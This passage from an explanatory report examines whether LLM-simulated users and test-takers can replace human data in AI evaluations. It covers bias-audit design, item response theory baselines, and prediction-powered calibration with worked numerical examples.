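To reduce drift, the researchers asked the simulated users for more details in both conditions. For each persona, they picked one of the answers at random, added it to the profile in both conditions and ran the experiment again. In the coaching example, this would mean deciding in advance whether each man is an athlete.

The effect on drift depended on which details were added. In the immigration experiment, region, income, education and marital status initially increased drift for some models. Details closer to the subject, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants, reduced it. Drift also fell for many models in the book and film experiments, but hardly at all for GPT-OSS-20B.

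The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates. But the study had no matching experiments with real people, so it can't show that the settled estimates were right. Some control questions were also imperfect. For instance, reading a political statement might slightly change a real person's answer about the importance of climate change.

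### What a sound audit varies, fixes and reports

An auditor should signal each group in more than one way. Vohra and Ravikiran used five pairs of names for each combination of race and gender, so that one unusual name couldn't determine the result. If the system will also see people's writing, the auditor should test dialect too. She should repeat the test with the employer's real adverts and instructions, and with each kind of output the employer will use, such as a score or a ranking.

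She also needs to check that the model detects the signal, because equal treatment of a group the model didn't identify is weak evidence of fairness. In most cases, the models in Gaebler and colleagues' study identified the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time. But when Keita and colleagues ran a similar check, models identified the intended group in only 48% of the Native American versions. In most of the rest, they responded that they couldn't tell.

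Everything else about the profiles has to stay the same, which is easy to get wrong. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions in one of their extra tests, Black names seemed to score about 0.4 points lower than White names on a scale from 1 to 5. But the Black names had been on weaker applications, and the effect vanished when the researchers compared the same applications. Candidates listed first also gained 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect at least comparable to the largest difference between groups, so the auditor should rotate the order. If a simulated user plays the profiles, the auditor should use negative controls to check that the simulation hasn't changed anything else about the person, for example by giving them a stereotyped way of speaking.

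A report on a matched-profile test should include how often the system's decisions change when the profile stays the same. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) measures this by scoring the original CVs several times. Young and Matthews cite a clinical AI agent that chose a different action in 8.7% of repeat runs. If changing the name on a profile altered that agent's decisions about as often, the changes would not be evidence of bias.

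An audit that finds no difference should also state how large a difference it could have missed. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this by planting artificial gaps in their triage rankings. They recovered a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. To estimate how many real applicants are losing interviews, an auditor has to run the test on a representative sample of the employer's own applications.

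## Can simulated test-takers stand in for a human baseline?

Simulated test-takers can't yet replace a human baseline. They sometimes rank exam questions roughly correctly by difficulty, but they usually get far more of them right than real people do and differ too little from one another. They can help a test developer decide which questions to try on people, but they can't show whether an AI system performs at a human level.

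### What a human baseline needs

A benchmark score of 85% could be ordinary for a twelve-year-old or out of reach for a professor, depending on the test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in the field average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, so a score of 85% is better than a typical expert's.

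"Human level" also depends on which humans take the test. Romero and colleagues complain that many baselines come from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or crowdworkers. They cite a review by Wei and colleagues (2025), which found baselines with small samples, different questions for people and models, or no estimates of uncertainty. If ten people average 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average has a standard error of about 5 points, so an AI system that scores 75% may be no better than the population those ten people came from.

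Testing conditions matter too, and benchmark developers rarely report them. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the AI system's. It also asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and justify the comparison they use instead. Developers who used simulated people would therefore have to show that the simulations are a valid substitute.

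### The Rasch model

Test developers use item response theory to separate a test-taker's ability from a question's difficulty. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and someone one unit more able has a 73% chance. The developer estimates both numbers from a record of who got which questions right, and usually sets the average test-taker's ability to zero. Once she knows the difficulties, she can compare test-takers who answered different questions.

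Suppose a person of average ability has a 70% chance of answering each question in a test correctly. Then each question's difficulty, b, is −ln(0.7/0.3), or −0.85. If simulated people of average ability have a 95% chance, b is −ln(0.95/0.05), or −2.94. An AI system that solves half of the questions has an ability equal to b, so its estimated ability would be −0.85 against the real people and −2.94 against the simulated ones.

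| Who sets the scale | Average test-taker's chance | Difficulty | AI system's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70% | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Simulated people | 95% | −2.94 | −2.94 |

The simulated scale places the AI system about two units too low. If people's abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the system does better than about 20% of people, but on the simulated scale it seems to beat only 0.2%. Evaluators could still use the scale to compare two AI systems, because it places both too low by the same amount.

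Simulated test-takers can make an AI system look too good if their abilities vary too little. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, had six models answer 20 college algebra questions 150 times each, and placed the results on a scale based on US undergraduates. GPT-4's simulated test-takers matched the students' average ability, but their standard deviation was 0.31, compared with 0.98 for the students. If ability is normally distributed in both groups, an AI system with an ability of 0.6 would rank above about 73% of the students and 97% of the simulated test-takers.

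### Strong models playing weak students

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared simulated pupils with 2,359 Norwegian children who answered questions about short texts. The children in the half of the sample used for comparison got 69% right. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, got 96% to 99% right when told to answer as a typical fifth-grader who "may not always answer correctly". For a question of average difficulty, that is a shift of roughly 2.3 to 3.4 units, larger than in the example above. Random guessing matched the distribution of the children's scores better than any model did.

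*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the Li teams mentioned earlier) tested 21 models on questions from four exams. Telling a model to play a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. On US medical licensing questions, GPT-5's score fell from 94.6% to 93.9%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 96.1% to 96.6%.

The weakest test-takers are missing from the simulated population. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-397B play students taking Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The weakest third of the real students got 22% of the science questions right, while their simulated versions got about 80%.

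Models can fail to simulate weak respondents even when the task doesn't require wrong answers. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) used a questionnaire in which Korean adults rated their own digital skills, so a weak respondent only had to choose "not at all". Among people aged 60 and over with at most a primary education, 86% chose the lowest rating for all seven computer skills. None of the matching personas did when gpt-oss-120b played them. Adding details about real people's access to and use of technology didn't restore the low ratings.

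Simulated test-takers can also do worse than real ones. On maths questions for Chinese third-graders, Jiang and colleagues' simulated pupils got about 50% right, while real pupils got 83%, so a fixed correction wouldn't work here either.

### Ranking questions by difficulty

A simulation that gets the scores wrong may still show which questions are harder than others. Some researchers have tested this by asking a model to rate each question's difficulty, as in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026). Others had models take the test, then estimated difficulty from the models' mistakes, as in *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

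| Study | Questions | Method | Rank correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 20 in algebra | Six models take the test | −0.07 to 0.87 |
| Li and colleagues | 4,183 from four exams | 21 models take the test, with their results combined | 0.13 to 0.39 |
| Brant and colleagues | 1,031 from Brazil's national exam | Ten models rate the questions | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| Acquaye and colleagues | 631 from US maths tests | Ten models play classes of students | Up to 0.78 for one model and 0.82 for three combined |

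All ten models in Brant and colleagues' study underestimated the difficulty of the questions they rated. Even with its best prompt, each model's ratings had a larger typical error than assigning every question the average difficulty.

Simulated classes did much better in Acquaye and colleagues' study. Each class had 300 students at four levels of ability, in fixed proportions based on typical US results. The study's figure of 0.82 is somewhat inflated because the researchers combined the models that had done best on the same questions. Averaging all ten models gave 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the school grade.

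Models that were worse at maths often simulated students better. Gemma 2 27B, which solved 74% of the questions itself, reached 0.78 for the oldest students, while Qwen2.5-32B solved 93% and reached about 0.5. A model that struggles with some of the questions at least makes mistakes that can inform the simulation. In Li and colleagues' medical exam, over 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for people, so the models' mistakes revealed very little about what people find hard.

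The simulated students also often made different mistakes from real students. The two groups had the same most common wrong answer on 31% to 47% of Acquaye and colleagues' questions. Picking a wrong answer at random would match the real students' most common one 25% to 33% of the time, depending on the number of options.

A model can rank questions accurately by difficulty and still give difficulty estimates that are too far off to use. GPT-3.5 had the highest rank correlation in Liu and colleagues' study, 0.87, but its difficulty estimates were typically off by 1.9 units. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tested 18 models on three subjects and found none reliable enough to replace people in a pilot study.

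### Specifying what a student can't do

Telling a model to answer as a "weak student" is vague. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, education researchers Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead told the model which of five fraction skills each simulated student had or lacked. They compared the simulated results with those of 536 real students on 15 subtraction questions. The table shows results for Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning turned on, which improved the most.

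| Simulated students | Rank correlation | Average error in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No skill profile | 0.24 | 6.0 units too easy |
| Random skill profiles | 0.86 | 1.0 unit too hard |
| Profiles in realistic proportions | 0.90 | 0.4 units too easy |

Here the stronger models generally did best, while Mistral Small 3.2 made the questions look almost three units too hard in all three conditions. This may be because a model needs some skill to predict which questions a student who can't borrow from a whole number will miss. When a model is told only that the student is weak, the same skill makes it harder to imitate that student.

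The last row depends on human data, since Zhou and colleagues estimated the proportions from the same 536 students' answers to the same 15 questions. Random profiles need only a list of skills, so a developer could use them for a new test. But the evidence comes from one short test on a narrow topic, with data that researchers have used since 1990 and that the models may have seen.

Jiang and colleagues gave the model a student's earlier answers and asked it to predict what that student would do next, rather than to role-play the student. On the Brazilian exam, this brought the average simulated score to 38%, compared with 39% for real students and about 82% for role-play. The method was much less accurate about individual answers. It correctly predicted whether a student would solve a question 63% of the time, while predicting that every student would fail every question would be right 61%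 of the time.

Models can also be trained on real students' mistakes. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to reproduce the errors of students at different levels estimated the difficulty of new questions much better than standard statistical prediction. Like Jiang and colleagues' method, this approach needs answers from real students first.

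### When related models set the scale

A simulated baseline becomes circular when the model simulating the test-takers is related to the AI system being tested. Comparisons with simulated public opinion have the same problem.

| Share answered correctly | Factual questions | Spatial puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50% | 90% |
| Simulated people | 85% | 45% |
| AI system from the same model family | 90% | 45% |

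The AI system scores much higher than real people on facts and much lower on puzzles, but it looks about average on both when compared with the simulated people. If the developer kept only the "hard" questions for a tougher version of the test, she would keep the puzzles, which most people find easy.

Using another company's model as the simulator may not solve this. Li and colleagues found that models' difficulty ratings agreed more with one another than with human results, particularly among the stronger models. A varied group of models may help a little. In *RIDE* (2025), a study of maths questions, difficulty estimates based on 35 models correlated at 0.34 with human ratings, compared with 0.28 for estimates based only on Qwen models. Neither study measured how much a related AI system would gain or lose.

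Including a few people doesn't necessarily stop models from being measured on a scale set by their own answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four language models with three physicians on 50 clinical cases, in which both groups' answers set the scale. Each model's repeated runs counted as simulated respondents, so the models may have largely determined the scale used to compare them with the physicians.

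### Mixing simulated and human answers

Liu and colleagues also tested whether simulated answers could supplement a small human sample. They set the scale in four ways and compared each result with the difficulties they had estimated from all their human data.

| Who set the scale | Rank correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 students | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 50 students and the 50 simulated ones most like them | 0.89 | 0.54 |
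| Equal numbers of students and resampled simulated ones | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 100 resampled simulated students | 0.86 | 1.78 |

Adding the closest matches changed almost nothing. The resampled mix, which drew on the six models in proportions learned from the human data, improved the ranking but made the difficulty estimates less accurate. That could suit a tutoring program that orders exercises, but not a comparison of an AI system with people. The 50 students' answers were also part of the data used to judge the results, which makes the first three rows look better than they should. Even so, the typical error was 0.55 with 50 people and 1.78 with 100 simulated students, which suggests that a small human sample is more useful than a larger simulated one.

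Romero and colleagues use language models more narrowly, to adjust results from real people. They tell a model how often a group solved a question, describe the group, and ask how often the whole world population would solve it. To check the method, they had models estimate all participants' results from those of one subgroup. On a set of reasoning tests, GPT-5 Chat's estimates were off by 3.0 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for the unchanged subgroup results. On TIMSS, an international maths and science test, the adjustment made the estimates worse. The models' estimates had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the real results, compared with about 0.83 for the unchanged subgroup results.

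The final estimates can't be checked in the same way because nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues accept that judging test-takers on a scale defined by people may look circular, but reply that the average human foot can be used as a unit for measuring feet. That works if the average comes from measuring enough feet, but here a language model estimated the human average.

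## When is human data needed, and how can it correct a synthetic baseline?

Evaluators need human data when they want to know how often something happens with real people, how large a difference is, or which AI system real people would do better with. They don't need it if they are only looking for faults or ideas to investigate. If they have real and simulated results for the same cases, they can estimate the simulation's average error and remove it. The corrected result is about as trustworthy as the human sample behind it, but in the published studies, adding the simulation helped no more than collecting about 14% more human data would have.

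### Three ways to use simulated people

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies for using simulated people in behavioural research. Some researchers compare simulated people with real ones in a few studies and, if the match is good, use simulated people alone in similar studies. Others explore ideas with simulated people and then test the most promising ones on real people. A third group uses statistical calibration, which combines both kinds of data and uses the human answers to estimate and remove the error in the simulated ones.

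AI evaluators face the same choice. A developer might check a simulated customer against real ones on product returns, then rely on it to test how an agent handles fraud complaints. In doing so, the developer treats simulated and real customers as interchangeable.

### What partial validation can't rule out

Hullman and colleagues argue that a good match in some studies can't rule out systematic bias in the next one. They build on two conditions that Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) set out in *Large Language Models* for when economists can rely on a model's output.

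The first condition is that the validation material wasn't in the model's training data. Developers of the largest commercial models don't publish this data, so a researcher can usually meet the condition only with studies that are newer than the model.

The second condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the study compares. If a simulation is five points too high for one group of customers and five points too low for another, the overall average can be right while the gap between the groups is wrong by ten points. Pew, for example, found that its digital twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups.

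High accuracy doesn't prevent this. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment by Egami and colleagues (2024) that used artificial data. A model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a statistical analysis based on those labels was still off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To show that the errors are harmless in a particular study, a researcher would need people's answers to that study, which would make the simulation largely unnecessary.

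Partial validation can still be useful, although the argument is right that it gives no guarantee. Hullman and colleagues accept an important exception, which applies when a researcher lists every scenario she cares about and has people respond to a random selection. The simulation's accuracy on that selection is then a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. An evaluator could do this with a fixed set of customer service tasks by giving people a random sample of them.

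The choice of validation cases therefore matters a great deal. A random sample from the full list supports a conclusion about the rest, but researchers can infer very little about new questions from a convenient set of well-known ones. The digital-twin system THESEUS, for instance, was much less accurate on unfamiliar questions than on familiar political ones. Even a random sample shows only how accurate the simulation is overall, so the second condition can still fail for a particular comparison.

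### Exploring before a human study

A simulation used for exploration needs only to suggest something worth testing. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve such studies for companies, using personas from MatrAIx. In one, simulated professionals visited a networking website. About 98% reached the sign-up page, but only about 1% said they would register. Those who declined were mainly worried about identity checks and what would happen to their documents. The company could use this result to decide to test its privacy notices on people before redesigning its menus, but not to forecast how many real visitors would register.

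The direction of a simulated result can depend on the setup. In another study, Zhu and colleagues had simulated clients compare two revisions of a contract letter, one that changed only the liability terms and one that also changed the payment terms. With personas, acceptance was about 17 percentage points higher for the revision that changed both. Without personas, it was about 16 points lower. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the personas may not explain the whole reversal. Zhu and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for human testing, not as predictions.

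Exploration also has risks. Most effects in social science are small, and a small bias in the simulation can create or hide them. Hullman and colleagues cite four simulated experiments that got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, with both mistakes among the smaller effects. A false lead will probably fail when the researcher tests it on people. A good idea that simulated people reject is harder to recover, because nobody will test it. A researcher can guard against this by also testing a few of the rejected ideas on people. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish how they used simulations to choose their studies, together with the human results, so that others can see how well the screening works.

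### Correcting a synthetic average

Statistical calibration is the strategy to use when the evaluator needs a number. Its best-known form is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. In its simplest version,

corrected average = average of all simulated results + average of (human result − simulated result) over the pairs

A pair is a case for which the evaluator has both a human and a simulated result. On average, the first term equals the true figure plus the simulation's bias, and the second equals minus that bias, so the bias cancels, whatever its size.

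Suppose a shop's refund agent succeeds in 80% of 10,000 conversations with simulated customers. Real customers bring the agent 200 cases of the same kind, and it succeeds in 62% of them. When simulated customers bring it the same 200 cases, it succeeds in 79%. The corrected success rate is 0.80 + (0.62 − 0.79) = 0.63, or 63%.

The same sum can be written as 0.62 + (0.80 − 0.79), which shows that the simulation contributes only the one-point difference between its success rates on the full set and on the 200 cases. Its overall estimate of about 80% does not affect the result. The difference suggests that the 200 cases were slightly harder than usual, so the correction raises the human figure by one point.

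The correction is only worthwhile if it makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the corrected average is

√(variance of the differences / number of pairs + variance of the simulated results / number of simulated cases)

If the differences have a variance of 0.15 and the simulated results a variance of 0.16, the standard error with the simulation is √(0.15/200 + 0.16/10,000), or 0.028. For the 200 human results alone, the variance is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236 and the standard error is √(0.236/200), or 0.034. Without the simulation, an evaluator would need about 308 real customers to reach 0.028, so the effective sample size is about 308.

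The 95% margin of error shrinks from about 6.7 percentage points to 5.4. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs, so a million more simulated conversations would hardly reduce it.

### Weighting the simulation

The correction can also make the estimate less precise than using the human data alone. This happens if the variance of the differences is 0.30, which raises the standard error to 0.039. For pass/fail results, a variance of 0.15 means that the simulated and real outcomes differ in about 18% of pairs, and a variance of 0.30 means about 33%. In this example, the correction stops improving precision when about 26% of pairs differ.

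A weight λ, usually between 0 and 1, prevents this by controlling how much the simulation counts:

corrected average = human average + λ × (average of all simulated results − average of the simulated results in the pairs)

With λ = 1, this is the full correction, and with λ = 0 it is the human average alone. The weight that gives the smallest standard error is

λ = covariance of human and simulated results / (variance of simulated results × (1 + n/N))

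where n is the number of pairs and N the number of simulated cases. The covariance measures how strongly the two kinds of result rise and fall together. It is half of what remains when the variance of the differences is subtracted from the sum of the human and simulated variances. In the first case, it is (0.236 + 0.16 − 0.15)/2 = 0.123, so λ is 0.123/(0.16 × 1.02), or 0.75.

| | Outcomes differ in 18% of pairs | Outcomes differ in 33% of pairs |
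|---|---|---|
| Standard error, humans alone | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Standard error, full correction | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| Effective sample size, full correction | 308 | 155 |
| Best weight λ | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Standard error, weighted correction | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| Effective sample size, weighted correction | 329 | 213 |

If the simulated results are unrelated to the human ones, the best weight is zero and the evaluator relies only on her 200 people. In practice she has to estimate the weight from the same pairs, which reduces precision a little in small samples. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), a guide to software for these corrections, recommends choosing the weight on one half of the human data and applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves.

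With the best weight on the simulated results and an almost unlimited number of simulated cases, the effective sample size is n/(1 − ρ²), where n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between human and simulated results across cases. For 100 people, the effective sample size is 110 at a correlation of 0.3, 133 at 0.5, and 196 at 0.7. The answers of Peng and colleagues' digital twins had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the people they copied, which would raise the effective sample size from 100 to about 104.

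This is why variance collapse matters even when the evaluator can correct for bias. If the agent succeeded with every simulated customer, the simulation would predict the outcome correctly for 62% of the real ones. But it would not show which cases are harder, so it would add no information to the human sample. Simulation may help almost as little on τ-bench, because Kantharuban and Mueller's simulated users were poor at predicting which conversations with real people would succeed.

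### Conditions

The human sample has to come from the target population, or the evaluator has to reweight it to match. Suppose the 200 real customers are all American and the 10,000 simulated ones are all Kenyan. The correction subtracts 17 points because the simulation overestimated the agent's success rate with Americans by that much. If it overestimated the rate with Kenyans by only 5 points, the agent's true success rate with them is 75%, but the corrected figure is 63%.

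The real and simulated customers in a pair must also have the same task, agent and rules for success. If the real customers can see the agent's tool activity and the simulated customers can't, the correction will include the effect of that difference.

The model behind the simulation has to stay the same throughout. If the vendor updates it after the evaluator has collected the pairs, the average over the 10,000 simulated conversations might drop from 80% to 70%. Subtracting the old 17 points would then give 53%, although nothing has changed for real customers. The evaluator can keep her human results, but she has to rerun the simulated half of the pairs.

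She also shouldn't use the 200 human results both to improve the simulation and to measure its error. The simulation would look more accurate on those cases than it is on the other 10,000, so the correction would be too small.

Finally, the simulated results in the pairs must come from the same procedure as all the others. van Loon and Kanopka state this condition, but one of their examples breaks it. In its artificial data, a persuasive message raises attitude scores by 0.30. The recommended method needs two predictions for each simulated person, one with the message and one without. For the real people who saw the message, the example generates the with-message prediction from answers given after seeing it. For half of the simulated people, it generates the with-message prediction from answers given without the message, which makes the prediction too low. The method therefore estimates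 an effect of about 0.15 on average, however large the samples are. In the guide's first run, the estimate was 0.18.

A correction for one average doesn't carry over to other comparisons. A simulated customer may be too lenient towards one agent and too strict towards another, so each agent needs its own pairs. If the evaluator divides 200 real customers among five agents, each agent has 40 pairs and a standard error of about 0.06 even in the favourable case. She could reliably distinguish two agents only if their success rates differed by at least about 17 percentage points. The same applies to subgroups of customers.

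### What researchers have saved so far

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025, *The Mixed Subjects Design*) recommend planning experiments with both human and simulated participants from the start. People provide the reference data, and researchers calculate how many of them to replace with cheaper predictions. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* takes a similar approach. It calls replacing people with simulated respondents unreliable and uses the model's predictions as an extra measurement within a randomised experiment.

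Synthetic responses have only modestly reduced the amount of human data needed. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues (2025) started with 100 human answers in each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%.

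A 13% gain can still be worthwhile because predictions are cheap. If a human decision cost $5 and a prediction one cent, 11,275 human decisions would cost $56,375, while 10,000 human decisions plus the predictions needed for the correction would cost $51,100, about 9% less. These prices come from van Loon and Kanopka's guide and are not what Broska and colleagues paid.

The guide gives a more impressive example, in which a researcher has $5,000, enough to recruit 1,000 people. For a correction with a single weight, the best split its software finds is to recruit 960 people and spend the other $200 on 20,000 predictions, which gives the precision of about 1,840 people. But the predictions are artificial, and their correlations with the human answers are about 0.64 and 0.77. Broska and colleagues' 13% is closer to what a correlation of 0.35 would produce. Even with predictions as good as the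 artificial ones, the researcher spends 96% of the money on recruiting people.

Better models should increase the savings, but only up to the limit set by the human ceiling. Hullman and colleagues add that a person's opinions are often only weakly related to one another, which makes new answers hard for any model to predict.

They also ask whether a researcher who has enough human data for a stable correction still needs the simulation. For the refund agent, it probably isn't needed. The shop would make the same decision at 62% as at 63%, and the slightly smaller margin of error may not justify the extra work. The simulation is easier to justify for a large study in which 13% more participants would cost a lot.

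### How many people is a model worth?

Sometimes an evaluator has human answers to similar, older questions but none to a new one. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) use the older questions to decide how far to trust simulated answers to the new one.

For each older question, Huang and colleagues calculate a confidence interval from simulated answers and check whether it contains the human average. An interval based on few answers is wide and usually contains it, but as answers are added, the interval narrows around the simulation's own average and misses the human one if the simulation is biased. The researchers increase the number of answers until the intervals miss too often, and then generate only that many for the new question. After adjusting for the extra width they build into the intervals, they interpret this number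 as how many real people's answers would be as informative as the model's.

The June 2026 version tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o did best on 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys, where its simulated answers were about as informative as a survey of 58 people. On 412 school maths questions, every model was about as informative as 20 pupils or fewer. The margin of error on an evenly split yes-or-no question is about 13 percentage points with 58 people and about 22 with 20 pupils. A company that generates 10,000 simulated answers and reports a margin of one point is therefore claiming far more precision than the model can provide.

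The figure of 58 is cautious because the interval has to hold for about 95% of the questions, so the questions on which the model does worst largely determine the figure. On a typical question, GPT-4o may be closer to the public than 58 random people would be. But the figure may also be too high, since the Pew results are public and could have been in the models' training data. The proof that the figure can be read as a number of people covers only yes-or-no questions, while the opinion questions had five possible answers. None of the eight models is among the strongest available today.

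The method shows that partial validation can be useful if the evaluator accounts for the error it reveals. The interval is wide enough to allow for the bias seen on earlier questions, so she doesn't have to assume that the simulation is unbiased. The method still assumes that the new question resembles the earlier ones, and the intervals are right only on average across such questions.

### Positions on acceptable use

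In May 2026, an AI task force commissioned by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US survey researchers, published *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*. In it, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) rate data collection as the riskiest of the tasks for which survey researchers use AI. They see particularly serious risks in using synthetic responses for anything beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilot studies and exploratory checks. AAPOR's council accepted the report, but the opinions in it are the authors' own.

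Rothschild and colleagues want every survey that uses AI to disclose which tasks AI performed, how many humans responded, and how people validated and supervised the work. Reporting the number of human respondents would reveal a poll that has none. They also warn researchers not to assume that a model that did well on one task will do well on another, or that its past performance will continue, and not to rely on language models alone to evaluate other language models' work. Many of the tests of simulated users in earlier sections would not meet that last standard, because a language model judged the transcripts and few or no people checked its judgments.

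NORC at the University of Chicago argues in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* that trustworthy research depends on high-quality human data. This is consistent with the evidence, but NORC runs surveys of real people and so has an interest in that conclusion.

Anthis and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, calling social simulations with language models "a promising research method" in their title. But according to Hullman and colleagues, only one of the 53 studies in their review compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with people's predictions of the same results. Most of the favourable results therefore provide little evidence about how simulations perform on new scenarios, though this doesn't show that they fail.

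FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages US opinion polls, takes the strictest position. *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) responds to a news report that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem. The report looked like coverage of any other poll, but the company Aaru had simulated the respondents. FiftyPlusOne now excludes all polls with simulated respondents, including hybrids that also use real ones.

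Its first reason is that pollsters are supposed to ask people what they think, whereas a simulation only predicts what they would say. The second is that averaging polls works because different pollsters make partly different mistakes and each sample has a known size. Simulated polls may share the same training data and even draw on earlier polls, so their mistakes won't cancel out, and their apparent sample size is meaningless.

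The statistical reason for excluding polls with simulated respondents is convincing for fully simulated polls but weaker for hybrid ones. If a pollster corrects the simulated answers with a proper human sample, the result has a valid margin of error and the model's bias largely disappears. A poll that simply adds 500 simulated respondents to 500 real ones has neither advantage. FiftyPlusOne would have to examine each pollster's method to tell the two kinds of hybrid poll apart. If a proper correction adds only about 13% to the effective sample size, FiftyPlusOne loses little by excluding both.
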